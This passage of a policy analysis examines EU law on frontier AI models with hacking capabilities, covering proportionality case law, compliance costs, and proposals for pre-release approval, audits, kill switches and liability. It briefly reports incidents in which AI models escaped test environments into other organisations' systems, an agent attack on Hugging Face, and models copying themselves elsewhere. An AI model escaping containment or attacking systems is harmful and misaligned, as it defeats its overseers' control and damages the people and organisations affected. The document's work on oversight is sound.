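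The other main criticism concerns dependence on American decisions, which Euronews' *Brussels pitches AI cybersecurity plan amid dependence on US models* (2026) raised in its headline on the day the plan appeared. At the G7 summit in June, French President Emmanuel Macron warned that the United States could "turn off the switch" from one day to the next, according to National Law Review. The Commission agrees about the danger. Its president, Ursula von der Leyen, said on 30 November that a Europe reliant on foreign AI would be "at the mercy of others", as Yeni Şafak's *Von der Leyen urges Europe to accelerate AI adoption and tech sovereignty* reports. The Commission wants to develop European models, but that will take years, and a shutdown can happen in an evening. It has already awarded computing time to a consortium that is to build an open-source model.

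The dependence matters more for some kinds of software than others. When Microsoft or the Linux Foundation repairs a flaw that Mythos has found, European users get the repair too. A hospital that buys all its software needs timely updates more than it needs its own access to the model. The dependence most disadvantages European makers of software that no Glasswing member examines, such as patient-record systems or railway signalling. The blueprint would do the most good if it gave these makers high priority for access.

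In the meantime, the Commission recommends using AI tools that are already available, including open-source models. Nobody can remotely switch off an open-weight model that runs on a defender's own servers. But many of the strongest are Chinese, so relying on them creates a different dependence. They are also less capable than the frontier models. National Law Review cites a US government evaluation that found the Chinese model GLM-5.2 comparable overall to Claude Opus 4.6, which came out about six months earlier. Such a model can still find many ordinary flaws, but not necessarily those that Mythos or Astra would find. Running it also takes a great deal of computing power. The plan would provide this through access to the AI Factories, but that is the only one of its nine actions without a date.

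## Proportionality and the dispute over excessive regulation

EU law must suit its aim and burden companies no more than the aim requires. The AI Act's duties for systemic-risk models would probably survive a challenge on this ground, because the Court of Justice overturns legislation on complex technical risks only when it is plainly unsuitable. Whether the duties are wise is a political question, and Meta, many large European companies and the US government think the rules go too far. Neither side has a reliable figure for what the duties cost. A rough calculation suggests that an external cyber evaluation is cheap for a large developer, and that the weeks it takes matter more than the fee.

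### The three-part test

Under Article 5(4) of the Treaty on European Union, part of the treaty's *Common Provisions*, EU action "shall not exceed what is necessary to achieve the objectives of the Treaties". The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Afton Chemical Limited v Secretary of State for Transport* (2010) shows how judges apply the principle. Afton made MMT, a manganese additive for petrol. EU legislators had limited it to 6 mg of manganese per litre from 2011 and 2 mg from 2014, which Afton called a ban in all but name. The Court's test has three parts:

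- The measure must be appropriate for reaching a legitimate aim.
- If several measures would be appropriate, legislators must choose the least onerous.
- The disadvantages must not be out of proportion to the aim.

Afton lost its case. The Court gives legislators broad discretion when they make political, economic and social choices and have to assess complex facts, and it intervenes only if a measure is "manifestly inappropriate".

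The Court of Justice of the European Union applied the same standard in *Czech Republic v European Parliament and Council of the European Union* (2019), a challenge to stricter EU gun rules. It held that a measure need not be the only possible one or the best. Legislators must still rely on objective criteria, consider whether the aim justifies even substantial losses for some businesses, and be able to show the basic facts behind their choice. The Court judges a law by the information available when legislators adopted it. Evidence from 2026 that training computation is a poor guide to hacking skill would therefore not be enough to invalidate a threshold adopted in 2024.

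A developer might do better to challenge how the law was prepared. The Commission's 2021 proposal had no chapter on general-purpose models. Parliament and the Council added one during the negotiations, so the original impact assessment did not cover it. But an impact assessment does not bind legislators, and in the gun case the Court accepted that they can sometimes do without one if they have enough other information. The developer would therefore have to show that the legislators lacked that information.

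In *Balancing Competences?*, Petersen and Chatziathanasiou describe the Court's review of EU measures as deferential. They also argue that Article 5(4) mainly protects the autonomy of member states, which makes it an awkward basis for a company's complaint. But companies can also rely on proportionality as a general principle of EU law.

The limit affected Afton in the same way as every other producer, so it was unclear whether Afton could sue the EU directly, and it went through a British court instead. A frontier developer would more likely dispute the Act's validity while contesting a Commission fine. It could also argue that the fine was disproportionate, which is more likely to succeed because the Court can reduce a fine without finding the Act invalid.

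### Precaution under scientific uncertainty

The precautionary principle lets authorities act against a possible serious harm before scientists have established how likely it is. In the MMT case, no independent body had assessed the health effects, and studies by carmakers and by MMT producers had reached very different conclusions. The Court of Justice held that legislators could act without full proof, provided they identified the possible harm, used the most reliable data available, and treated all producers alike. The limit was also temporary, pending a proper test method, which counted in the legislators' favour.

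The Court of Justice of the European Union also relied in part on the principle in *Pillbox v Secretary of State for Health* (2016), a case about electronic cigarettes. The Court accepted that the product's novelty justified specific rules, and upheld a requirement that manufacturers notify authorities six months before selling a new product. The AI Act is more lenient about timing. The developer of a frontier model must notify the Commission early that the model exists, but it can deliver its safety report on the day of release and does not have to wait for a reply.

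It is less clear how far the principle extends to cyberattacks. The EU treaties mention it under environmental policy, and both of these judgments concern health. An attack that closes a hospital endangers health, but the theft of a company's designs does not. Legislators may not need the principle, because they already have discretion on complex technology. The uncertainty is also different, because nobody knew whether MMT was harmful at the permitted doses, whereas AISI's tests leave little doubt that models can attack some networks. The tests do not show how often criminals will succeed with these models.

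The Regulatory Review's *European Court of Justice Fails to Scrutinize Precautionary Principle*, on the Court's Gowan judgment, reports the criticism that the principle gives policymakers little guidance and widens their discretion. The criticism is fair here, because precaution can justify regulating models before a catastrophe but gives no basis for choosing between a threshold of 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, and the Court would probably accept either.

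### How the Act grades its burdens

The AI Act and the Code of Practice vary the burden in three ways.

| Basis | Lighter treatment | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Class of model | Models outside the systemic-risk class have mainly documentation and copyright duties; open-source ones have fewer | The Commission can designate a smaller model |
| Size of firm | Recital 109 calls for simpler ways for small firms to comply; Article 56(5) wants reporting commitments in codes to reflect size | The four duties in Article 55 still apply |
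| Similarity to an assessed model | A "similarly safe or safer" model can skip external evaluation under the Code | The provider must show the similarity |

Company size has the least effect on a developer's obligations. A company with 30 employees that trains a model just above the threshold may be able to write shorter reports, but it has the same four duties as OpenAI. There is a good reason for this, since a stolen model is equally dangerous to a hospital whether 30 or 3,000 people built it. But a small company has less revenue to pay for the same tests, and the worked figures below show that the difference is large.

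### The case that the rules go too far

Meta's refusal to sign the Code is the best-known protest from a model developer. *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025) reports that Joel Kaplan, Meta's global affairs chief, said the company refused mainly because the Code creates legal uncertainty and contains "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act". He also expected the Code to "throttle" the development and release of frontier models in Europe.

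The second reason has some basis. Article 55 requires evaluation but does not mention external evaluators or a 20-day testing period, both of which come from the Code. But the Code is voluntary, so Meta can show compliance in another way. The complaint about uncertainty is weaker, because a company that rejects the Code has only the much vaguer wording of the Act to rely on.

European companies mostly objected to the timetable. In a July 2025 letter, the heads of companies and associations asked the Commission to suspend the Act for two years. heise online's *Almost 50 European company bosses call for pause in AI Act implementation* counts 46 signatories, including Airbus, Lufthansa, Mercedes-Benz and Mistral. They criticized "unclear, overlapping and increasingly complex EU regulations" and wanted the pause to cover general-purpose models as well as high-risk systems. According to Bloomberg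 Law's *ASML, Airbus, Mistral Ask EU to Delay Start of AI Act Rules* (2025), the letter was aimed at the rules for the most powerful models. IAPP's *European Commission holds firm on AI Act implementation timeline* reports that the Polish government also raised a possible pause in June 2025 and that the Czech government asked for a delay of at least two years.

The companies' complaint about timing was reasonable, because the Commission published its guidance on general-purpose models on 18 July 2025, only 15 days before the duties began. But the Commission could not fine anyone until a year after that, which gave providers much of the time they had asked for. Mistral signed the Code soon after asking for the pause, so at least one developer that wanted a delay found the Code workable.

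The critics most often quote the 2024 report on competitiveness by Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister and head of the European Central Bank. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2025), the report warns that excessive regulatory and administrative burdens can hold back EU companies, and criticises unclear overlaps between the AI Act and data protection law. The report also uses the computation threshold as an example of precautionary rules that can hamper innovation.

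A year later, Draghi called the Act "a source of uncertainty" and asked for a pause in the rules on high-risk systems, in a speech covered by *Draghi calls for pause to AI Act to gauge risks* (Kroet and Genovese, 2025). But he also said that the codes of practice and the Commission's guidelines had "clarified responsibilities". Many who cite him leave out this distinction, but it makes his speech hard to use as an argument against the duties on frontier models.

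*Draghi's Competitiveness Report Shows Why the EU Needs a Pro-Innovation Approach* (2024), from the American think tank ITIF, argues that the EU should ideally rescind the Act and start again with narrow rules for each sector, though it considers this politically impossible. Sector rules might work for AI that reads X-rays or sorts job applications, but they would do little about attackers, who use a general model without declaring a sector.

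Some companies call the Act outdated. Its risk levels for AI systems do date from the 2021 proposal, before ChatGPT, and it contains little about agents. The duties in Article 55 are less dated because they don't specify a particular technique or test, so a company assessing cyber risk in 2026 must consider the risks that exist at that time.

The US government objects to EU digital rules as a whole. At a Paris summit in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry just as it was taking off. Later that year President Trump threatened "substantial additional tariffs" on countries whose laws target American technology companies, as Kroet and Genovese report. The Commission replied that it had a sovereign right to regulate economic activity on its territory. The Google fine that angered Trump in July 2026 came under a competition law for digital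 markets, not the AI Act.

The Act applies to Mistral as it does to OpenAI, so its text does not support the charge of discrimination. In practice the duties fall mostly on American companies because they build most of the strongest models. No provider needs the Commission's approval to release a model, so The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* overstates the EU's role when it argues that American developers now face demands for pre-release review from both Washington and Brussels. The US government evidently accepts strict controls of its own on frontier models, since its licence order of June 2026 stopped Anthropic overnight from serving foreign users, a heavier restriction than any the Commission has yet imposed under the Act.

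### How few companies the strictest duties reach

Defenders of the Act reply that very few companies have to meet the systemic-risk duties. The Commission sent safety questions to about 10 developers in 2026, and Epoch AI's 2025 list of models above the threshold included models from 12 developers. Airbus and Lufthansa signed the letter as companies that use AI. Neither is known for training frontier models, and suspending Article 55 would not have reduced their own compliance work.

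The developers have also taken a milder tone than the letter. The Next Web reports that when the Commission gained its enforcement powers, an OpenAI executive said the company had "collaborated closely" with it, and Google promised to meet all applicable rules. Companies under investigation, or at risk of it, have reason to be polite to the regulator.

The reply has two weaknesses. First, regulation can also affect thousands of European customers if it leads a provider to raise prices, delay a model or remove a function. Second, the number of providers covered may grow, because the threshold is fixed while training gets cheaper. If a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second and costs $2 an hour to rent, 10^25 FLOP takes about 7 million chip-hours, or $14 million. Most start-ups could not afford that, but a well-funded one could. In a few years the same run may cost a fraction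 of that, and if the threshold has not changed by then, the companies above it will no longer be few and very large.

### What compliance costs

The official compliance cost figures are for high-risk systems. In its 2021 impact assessment, the Commission estimated that bringing an average system worth about €170,000 into compliance would cost €6,000 to €7,000, and that checking it would cost another €3,000 to €7,500. The Commission calculated these figures by listing the necessary tasks and pricing the work before anyone had done it.

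The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank affiliated with ITIF, published a far higher estimate that year, putting the Act's cost to the European economy at €31 billion over five years. The Center applied a 17% overhead to a broad range of expected AI investment. Researchers who had worked on the Commission's underlying study objected that 17% was the maximum, for companies that did none of the required work already, and that it applied only to high-risk systems. The objection is convincing, so the €31 billion figure is not a reliable estimate of the Act's cost.

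Neither calculation covers the cost of complying with Article 55, and there is no reliable public estimate of it. The developers could supply one, but they would first have to separate what EU law makes them do from what they would do anyway. OpenAI tested Astra under its own Preparedness Framework, and Californian law also requires large developers to publish a safety framework. If a company already spends €10 million testing a model and the Act adds €1 million of tests and reports, the Act costs it €1 million. A company that did no testing before would face the full €11 million, but the public would also have the most reason to worry about its model.

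### Delayed releases in the EU

Critics often cite products that reached Europe late or not at all. ITIF points to Meta, which withheld its latest model from the EU in 2024 over regulatory concerns. Anthropic released its chatbot Claude in the EU in May 2024, ten months after releasing it in the United States and Britain. OpenAI's video generator Sora arrived in February 2025, nearly three months late.

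The delays were real, but they are poor evidence about the effects of the systemic-risk duties, which applied to new models only from August 2025. Meta's main complaint in 2024 was about how data protection law applied to its use of Europeans' posts for training. Companies may have held back partly because they expected the AI Act, but outsiders cannot measure how much this mattered. Anthropic's own selection of partners and the US licence order caused much of the delay in European access to Mythos, the most important case of 2026.

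To show that the Act delays models, a researcher would have to compare US and EU release dates for the same products before and after August 2025, include products that arrived on time, and separate the AI Act's effects from those of data protection and competition law. The public argument rests instead on individual cases, and companies publicize withheld products more than those released on time. Whether a proven delay counted against the Act would depend on its cause. The law is working as intended if a developer holds a model back for a month because its testers found that the safeguards fail, but a month spent arguing about which form to use is wasted.

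### What the Digital Omnibus relaxed

The appeals led to a change in the law. On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed a package to simplify its digital rules, and in June 2026 the European Parliament approved the AI part, the Digital Omnibus on AI, by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. The omnibus postponed the main duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products covered by other EU safety laws. It also removed overlapping rules on machinery, but made the Act stricter in one respect by banning AI tools that produce fake nude images of people or child sexual abuse material.

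It changed very little for frontier models. The threshold, the four duties in Article 55 and the August 2026 start of enforcement stayed the same, but the AI Office gained supervision of systems that developers build on their own models. Legislators thus did roughly what Draghi had asked for in his speech. They delayed the high-risk rules and left the rules on the most capable models unchanged, although some companies had wanted both paused.

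The delay still leaves a gap in cybersecurity protection. The high-risk rules require the AI systems they cover to resist attack, including those used as safety components in critical infrastructure. An operator that installs such a component in a power grid will not benefit from that requirement until December 2027, although models that can find the component's flaws are already in use. Other laws on software and essential services fill part of the gap.

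In July 2025 more than 50 organisations, including Access Now and the European consumer group BEUC, warned against reopening the Act without credible evidence that this was necessary. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Simplifying European AI Regulation* takes a position between them and industry, arguing that simplification should mean more precise rules with clear responsibilities, not fewer protections. By that standard, removing the duplicate machinery rules was simplification, but postponing a duty makes it clearer only if the authorities use the time to finish the standards.

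### External cyber evaluation: does it suit its aim?

The three-part test is easiest to apply to a single duty. Kestrel, the imagined model from earlier sections, is better at hacking than anything its developer has sold before. Under the Code, qualified outsiders must test it before release. The aim is to learn how much damage Kestrel could do and whether its safeguards hold, while the developer can still change them.

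Outside testing can serve that aim. The conclusions of the MMT studies depended on whether carmakers or additive producers had paid for them, and a developer's tests of its own product could be biased in the same way. Irregular, which tested Astra in cooperation with OpenAI, described its success against hardened targets more cautiously than OpenAI did in its own announcement. An outside test gives the AI Office a second measurement, though it will not always find more danger.

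Open-weight models are the main reason to doubt that the duty achieves much. In July 2026, AISI estimated that two Chinese models were 4 to 7 months behind the most capable models on cyber tasks. If people can soon download an equally capable model and remove its refusals, careful testing of Kestrel only postpones the danger.

The gap still matters. AISI estimated in February that the length of task models could handle was doubling every 4.7 months. At that pace, a model with a lead of 4 to 7 months can handle tasks 1.8 to 2.8 times as long. The lead also gives software makers time to repair flaws. A company that needs 140 days to repair 100 flaws could finish within a seven-month lead but not a four-month one. The AI Act also covers developers that release open-weight models with systemic risk in the EU, including Chinese developers, although an attacker can download the weights from elsewhere.

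Two models are weak evidence for a general estimate, and a model can match another on test tasks without matching it in a long attack on a real network. But the US government judged GLM-5.2 to be about six months behind in overall ability, which fits the same range. With a lag this short, the duty probably provides months of protection rather than years. That is legally sufficient, since the Court of Justice upheld the MMT limit because it reduced a possible harm, without asking whether the limit eliminated that harm.

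Another objection is that restrictions also take tools away from defenders. Suppose Kestrel receives 100,000 requests about exploits, of which 1,000 are malicious. A filter that stops 95% of the malicious requests and 10% of the legitimate ones would block 950 malicious requests and 9,900 legitimate ones. The attackers could switch to an open-weight model, but a hospital's security team might lack the staff to run one.

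This objection applies more to safeguards than to testing. An evaluation doesn't block requests, and it may show that the developer can safely relax a filter. But it does affect defenders if they have to wait for it. Giving Kestrel early to a few European security teams probably places it on the market, so the developer would have to finish the evaluation first. Four weeks is 13% to 23% of a lead of 4 to 7 months, a serious loss if defenders spend those weeks without the model.

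### Less burdensome alternatives

Internal testing alone would be cheaper, but it would not be independent, and independence is the purpose of the duty. Testing after release would save time and could work reasonably well for a model on the developer's own servers, because the developer can add safeguards later, but it would be useless for a model with open weights. Strict rules for software makers reduce the harm from any attacker and are needed anyway, but the AI Office cannot learn from them what Kestrel can do.

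A better alternative is to let one evaluation count for several regulators. If AISI has already tested Kestrel on its hardest cyber ranges, the developer should not have to pay a firm to repeat the work for the AI Office. The Code's criteria for evaluators concern expertise and independence, and do not seem to exclude a government institute. If the AI Office rejected good foreign tests without a reason, it would be asking for more than its aim requires, and the duty would be open to challenge on this part of the proportionality test.

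The Code already avoids some unnecessary work through its exception for similarly safe models. It would be reasonable to also let developers start external testing on a nearly finished version, provided the evaluators check the final version for important changes.

### Cost and time against the benefit

There are no published prices for an external cyber evaluation, so these figures rest on assumptions and treat a dollar as equal to a euro. Eight specialists working for 20 business days at €1,500 a day would cost €240,000. A hundred long attack runs at $429 each, the median for GPT-6 Astra in AISI's Zero Energy test, would add about €43,000. If the evaluators also had to build a new range, ten people working on it for five months would add roughly €1.6 million.

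| | Existing tests, about €0.28 million | With a new range, about €1.9 million |
|---|---|---|
| Share of €20 billion turnover | 0.001% | 0.01% |
| Share of €40 million turnover | 0.7% | 4.7% |
| Share of a $14 million training run | 2% | 13% |

The fee is negligible for a company with a turnover of €20 billion, but the delay may not be. If Kestrel would earn €1 billion in its first year, a four-week delay postpones about €77 million in revenue, some 40 times the cost of the more expensive evaluation. The company would still receive most of that money later, but it could permanently lose some customers to a rival. A developer can avoid much of the delay by running the external tests alongside its own.

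The burden on developers has to be weighed against the damage a bad release could do. Suppose a four-week delay cost the developer €20 million in lost business, and an evaluation had a 1% chance of preventing attacks that would cost hospitals and companies €5 billion. The expected benefit would be €50 million, more than the loss, but at a 0.1% chance it would be only €5 million. Nobody knows the probability, which is why the Court leaves such judgements to legislators. For a model like Kestrel, with a clear jump in hacking ability, the duty seems proportionate.

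The answer is less certain for the small company with a turnover of €40 million. Existing tests would cost it less than 1% of turnover, which it can probably afford. A new test range would cost almost 5%, which is a heavy burden if the company's model is no better at hacking than one already on sale. The Code's exception may not help, because a provider has to know the reference model well, and few small firms know a competitor's model in detail. Public test ranges, or free evaluations by a government institute, would cut the cost without weakening the test.

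## Proposals for new obligations

The European Commission considers existing law sufficient for frontier models with advanced cyber capabilities, and by early December 2026 it had proposed no new duties for their developers. Members of the European Parliament, campaigners and some AI executives want new rules, mainly approval before release, independent audits, legal conditions on access, a duty to be able to shut a model down, and civil liability. The case for audits and liability is strongest, because they would fill gaps that better enforcement of the AI Act cannot. Approval before release could prevent more harm, but it needs more testers than the Commission's AI Office has.

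### Why the Commission wants no new law

When the Commission presented its Action Plan on Cybersecurity and AI in July 2026, Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen told reporters that it would focus on enforcing existing rules and that no new legislation would accompany the plan, according to The Record's *EU unveils cyber plan to reduce reliance on foreign AI systems*. She kept to this position after the summer's incidents. At an October summit in Dublin, she repeatedly described the AI Act as enough to deal with autonomous agents (Jahangir, 2026, *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*).

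The European Commission reasonably points out that developers must already evaluate advanced models and assess their risks before placing them on the EU market. It has also barely used its powers to test models and order changes, so nobody yet knows how well the current duties work. Axel Voss, a German centre-right MEP and critic of the Commission, partly supports its argument. He complains that the Commission does not enforce the Act firmly enough and that companies do too little to keep control of their models. A new duty would not fix weak enforcement if the same small team had to enforce it.

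Some gaps would remain even with perfect enforcement. A fine does not compensate a hospital for a cyberattack, and the AI Act does not require developers to get permission before releasing a model.

### How the rules can change, and how fast

| Route | What it can change | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Guidelines | The Commission's published reading of the Act, which does not bind companies or courts | About three months for the 2025 guidelines, from consultation to publication |
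| New version of the Code of Practice | Detailed commitments for companies that sign | About nine months for the first version |
| Delegated act | The computation threshold, the designation criteria and the lists of required documentation | Drafting time, then three to six months for objections |
| Review clause (Article 112) | Nothing directly; the Commission reports and may propose amendments | First full report due in August 2029 |
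| Full amendment | Any part of the Act | About eight months for the Digital Omnibus; more than three years for the original Act |

The first three routes can make existing duties more precise, but they cannot create new ones. For example, the Commission could use the Code to ask for better containment of test environments, but not to make Meta accept audits, because Meta has not signed it. All five proposals need legislation to bind every developer.

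The Omnibus shows that the EU can legislate quickly, but legislators were trying to postpone duties before they began on 2 August. A proposal to add duties would have no such deadline and would face more opposition from industry. Even if it passed in eight months, the length of cyber tasks that models can handle would more than triple in that time at the pace AISI estimated in February.

Members who want new duties for frontier models could also try to add them to a later simplification package. The Omnibus set a precedent by combining postponements with new prohibitions and stronger enforcement tools, as The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes.

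### Approval before release

Farrell compares frontier models to medicines and would require an authority's consent before release. In a parliamentary debate on 22 October, Voss called for an international inspection regime modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. According to Soares (2026) in *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*, the regime would include mandatory testing before AI systems enter the market.

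For a model like Mythos, the developer would give the authority its test results and a version of the model without safeguards. The authority could approve general release, approve release to vetted users only, or refuse. The law would also have to cover limited releases, since Anthropic first gave Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations. A provisional approval within two weeks would let security teams use the model while the full assessment continued. Any materially stronger version would need a new decision, even if it kept the same name.

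Requiring approval would delay release. The EU's standard procedure for medicines allows up to 210 days for the scientific assessment, not counting pauses while the applicant answers questions. That is about seven months, which matches the longest estimate of how far open-weight models trail the frontier on cyber tasks. If AI models took as long to approve, defenders would get an approved model at about the time that criminals could download an equivalent.

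Staffing is just as difficult. Suppose about 10 developers each release four models a year, and each assessment takes four people 40 working days. The authority would need 6,400 person-days a year, or about 29 full-time employees working 220 days each. The AI Office's safety team had 38 people in July, and they already have other work.

Supporters could reply that an approval requirement need not cover most releases. If it applied only to models that did clearly better on cyber tests than any approved model, there might be five cases a year, which would take fewer than four full-time employees to handle. The law could also let the developer release the model if the authority missed a deadline. This narrower version is workable, but the authority would still need good cyber tests of its own, and the EU evaluation capacity in the Action Plan is not due until 2027.

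Approval at release would not have prevented the summer's incidents, because they happened during tests. It might also give developers a new defence in lawsuits, since they could point out that a public authority had judged their model safe.

On 30 November, the Commission's industrial advisers presented a blueprint on AI in industry that names certification of AI models and simpler rules as conditions for faster adoption, according to IO+'s *Europe must accelerate to catch up in AI* (2026). The certification seems meant to help factories and hospitals choose products, and it need not stop anyone from releasing an uncertified model.

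### Mandatory independent audits

The Code of Practice asks signatories to use external evaluators to measure what many new models can do. But neither the Code nor the AI Act requires regular audits to check whether the company itself has done what it promised or what the law requires.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for third-party evaluators in September. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*, comments that much of his programme had already become law in Europe in August 2025. This is only partly right, because Article 55 requires developers to evaluate their models but does not require outside evaluators. According to Uuk's summary, the autumn open letter to the EU's national leaders in the European Council objects that the most demanding obligations rest on providers' own declarations.

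An auditor who visited the developer of a model like Mythos could check:

- whether the testers used the version with the fewest safeguards and a realistic computing budget;
- whether test environments, including those of outside partners, had working barriers to the internet;
- whether every organisation with access met the published conditions;
- whether the register of copies of the weights was complete;
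- whether the company had reported every serious incident it knew of.

The second check could have found the configuration error at Irregular before Anthropic's models got into three organisations' systems. The last would help address the Scientific Panel's concern that many incidents go unreported.

The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, is an existing model for mandatory audits. It requires the largest platforms and search engines to pay for an independent audit every year. In the United States, Illinois's SB 315 requires annual independent audits of frontier developers from 2028, and California passed legislation on AI auditors in 2026.

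Auditors may be reluctant to criticise a company that pays them, and few people have the right skills. The Commission's criteria for independent evaluators may not be ready until 2027, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *European Commission announces new action plan to confront cybersecurity challenges*. An obligation that began before then might produce poor audits and unjustified confidence.

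A yearly audit could still be useful even though models' cyber skills improve quickly, because a company's methods for isolating tests, vetting users and protecting weights change more slowly. The law could require an extra audit after a serious incident or a large jump in capability. To reduce the conflict of interest, the AI Office could choose the auditor from an approved list and bill the developer.

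### Legal conditions on the use of cyber functions

Anthropic and OpenAI decide who may use their models' strongest cyber functions. The Commission's planned access blueprint will be guidance only, and no EU institution has formally proposed making the blueprint's criteria binding. Legislators who wanted to make them binding could create two different duties.

One proposal would require developers to keep unsuitable users out by verifying who their customers are, recording their use of the cyber functions for a limited time, and reporting suspicious activity. EU law already places similar duties on sellers of chemicals that can be made into explosives. Sellers may not supply the most dangerous ones to members of the public without a licence, and they must report suspicious transactions within 24 hours.

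The other proposed obligation would require a developer to treat suitable users fairly. For Mythos, Anthropic would have to publish its criteria for granting access, give reasons for refusing an applicant and, where the law allowed, warn European users before withdrawing the model. This duty would address the Commission's complaint about undisclosed criteria.

The first duty could harm the people it is meant to protect. A strict verification process could exclude independent researchers and volunteers who maintain open-source software, because they may not have a company registration or a security department. Criminals could avoid verification by using open-weight models or stolen accounts. A better rule would let people qualify through their work, for example by showing that they maintain the software they want to examine.

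The second duty could conflict with foreign law. When the US government restricted Mythos 5 in June, Anthropic could not lawfully have served a European hospital, whatever EU law required. The developer might also respond to a right of access by leaving the EU market. These are good reasons not to guarantee admission, but they do not apply to requiring developers to publish their criteria and explain refusals. Those requirements would take little effort to meet and would be the safest place to start.

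Neither duty works for open-weight models. A rule that restricted only hosted models could favour developers that publish their models' weights, unless legislators also limited the release of open-weight models with the same cyber capabilities.

### A duty to be able to shut a model down

British and American lawmakers have proposed "kill switch" rules. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, put forward an amendment to the UK's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would create a way to halt a runaway system before it damages critical national infrastructure, according to TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems*. He described it as a last resort. A similar bill in the US Congress, the AI Kill Switch Act, was at a very early stage.

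The AI Act already lets the Commission order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, and it requires high-risk AI systems to be built so that a person can stop them. It does not explicitly require the developer of a general-purpose model to prepare and practise a shutdown. A new rule could set a time limit for the shutdown, specify which staff may order it, require regular drills, and cover agents the developer uses internally.

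Anthropic's response to the US order in June showed that a hosted model like Mythos is harder to shut down selectively than completely. A useful rule would require a developer to be able to block a single customer, group of agents or dangerous function without cutting off a security team that is responding to an attack.

A shutdown rule would also be of little use without a monitoring requirement, because someone has to know when to use the switch. The attack on Hugging Face, for example, went on for three days.

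Europeans have a particular reason for caution, because the US government could order an American company to use its shutdown mechanism. Intruders who gained control of the mechanism could also disable tools that many defenders rely on. The rule could require several people to approve a complete shutdown and oblige the company to offer security teams a fallback. But it could not protect European users from a valid US order, or stop copies of open weights or a model that had copied itself to someone else's computers. The duty would add little work for a large developer, because any competent company should be able to stop its own agents.

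### Civil liability after the dropped directive

The Commission proposed an AI liability directive on 28 September 2022. Two years earlier, Parliament had asked for strict liability for operators of high-risk AI, according to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*. Victims would then not have had to prove that anyone was careless. The Commission's milder proposal would have made it easier to prove that an AI system had caused the damage. Companies and other organisations could have claimed compensation as well as individuals, according to Agence Europe's *Directive on AI liability still a long way from achieving unanimity*.

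The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025. In the October debate, Commissioner Jozef Síkela said that the Commission had supported the directive, but that national governments in the Council were reluctant and no agreement was in sight. He also said that the AI Act and the revised Product Liability Directive already cover some aspects of liability.

Socialist and Green members want to bring back the AI liability rules. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wants a liability act that also covers testing and development, according to *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026). Axel Voss, from the centre-right, and Brando Benifei, an Italian Socialist, propose an updated directive as part of a digital simplification package (Agence Europe, *MEPs Axel Voss and Brando Benifei*). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has also floated a liability framework for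 companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

Suppose a criminal gets around Mythos's safeguards and uses the model to shut down a hospital, costing it €5 million. The revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product, but only individuals can claim under it. An injured patient might receive compensation if the model was defective, but the hospital could not claim for its own losses. The directive also applies only to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, so it does not cover Mythos 5 or GPT-6 Astra as first released.

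The hospital could sue under national law, where it would usually have to prove that Anthropic was careless and that this caused the damage. Much of the evidence would be in Anthropic's logs. Legislators could help the hospital in three ways, each harder on the developer than the last:

1. A court could order the developer to disclose relevant logs and test results.
2. If the developer had breached its AI Act duties, the court could presume that the breach contributed to the attack unless the developer proved otherwise.
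3. The developer could be strictly liable for attacks its model carried out.

The difficulties are smaller in a case like Hugging Face, where the developer ran the agents itself and no criminal was involved in causing the damage. Covering testing, as Van Sparrentak wants, therefore matters less for proving who caused the harm than for settling the standard of care in a laboratory.

Arba Kokalari, the Swedish centre-right MEP who helped lead Parliament's work on the Omnibus, opposes a new liability law. She says the AI Act already gives the EU a full rulebook, and that European developers are falling behind American and Chinese ones. However, the AI Act does not resolve Benifei's objection that fines punish a company without compensating its victims. A better objection to strict liability is that the criminal chose to attack, and that a developer cannot prevent every misuse. If criminals closed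 40 hospitals and each closure cost €5 million, the €200 million bill would be 1% of annual turnover for a company with a turnover of €20 billion, but five times annual turnover for one with €40 million. Few insurers would cover that risk for a small developer at a price it could afford.

The first two steps avoid most of this problem, because a developer that met its duties would not face the presumption. They would also give companies a financial reason to keep good records and follow the AI Act. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green MEP, argues in *Abandoning the AI Liability Directive brings unacceptable risks* that companies need legal certainty and that without common European rules they get more fragmentation.

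Reviving older liability proposals unchanged would not address the cyber risks. A study published by Parliament in July 2025, summarised in Inside Privacy's *European Parliament study recommends strict liability regime for high-risk AI systems*, found both the Product Liability Directive and the withdrawn proposal inadequate and recommended strict liability for high-risk AI systems as the AI Act defines them. A general-purpose model such as Mythos does not fall into that category just because it can hack, so a new law would have to mention systemic-risk models explicitly.

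### What lawmakers have enacted elsewhere

American states have passed binding rules on frontier developers, even though the president opposes regulating AI. The federal government has preferred a voluntary agreement.

| Measure | Trigger | Main duties | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Training with more than 10^26 FLOP; fuller duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model; report critical incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Up to $1 million per violation |
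| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Large developers, with limits close to California's | Publish a safety framework; report incidents within 72 hours | Up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones |
| White House accord, September 2026 | A company's decision to sign | Internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee | None |

These laws are narrower than the AI Act. Their computation threshold is ten times higher, and a company that could be fined €600 million under EU law would hardly notice a fine of $1 million. Their duties mostly concern publication and reporting, and neither state requires a regulator's approval before release. The laws are good evidence that incident reporting is politically acceptable in the United States, and Illinois's law suggests that audits are too, but neither law is evidence that requiring approval before release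 would be.

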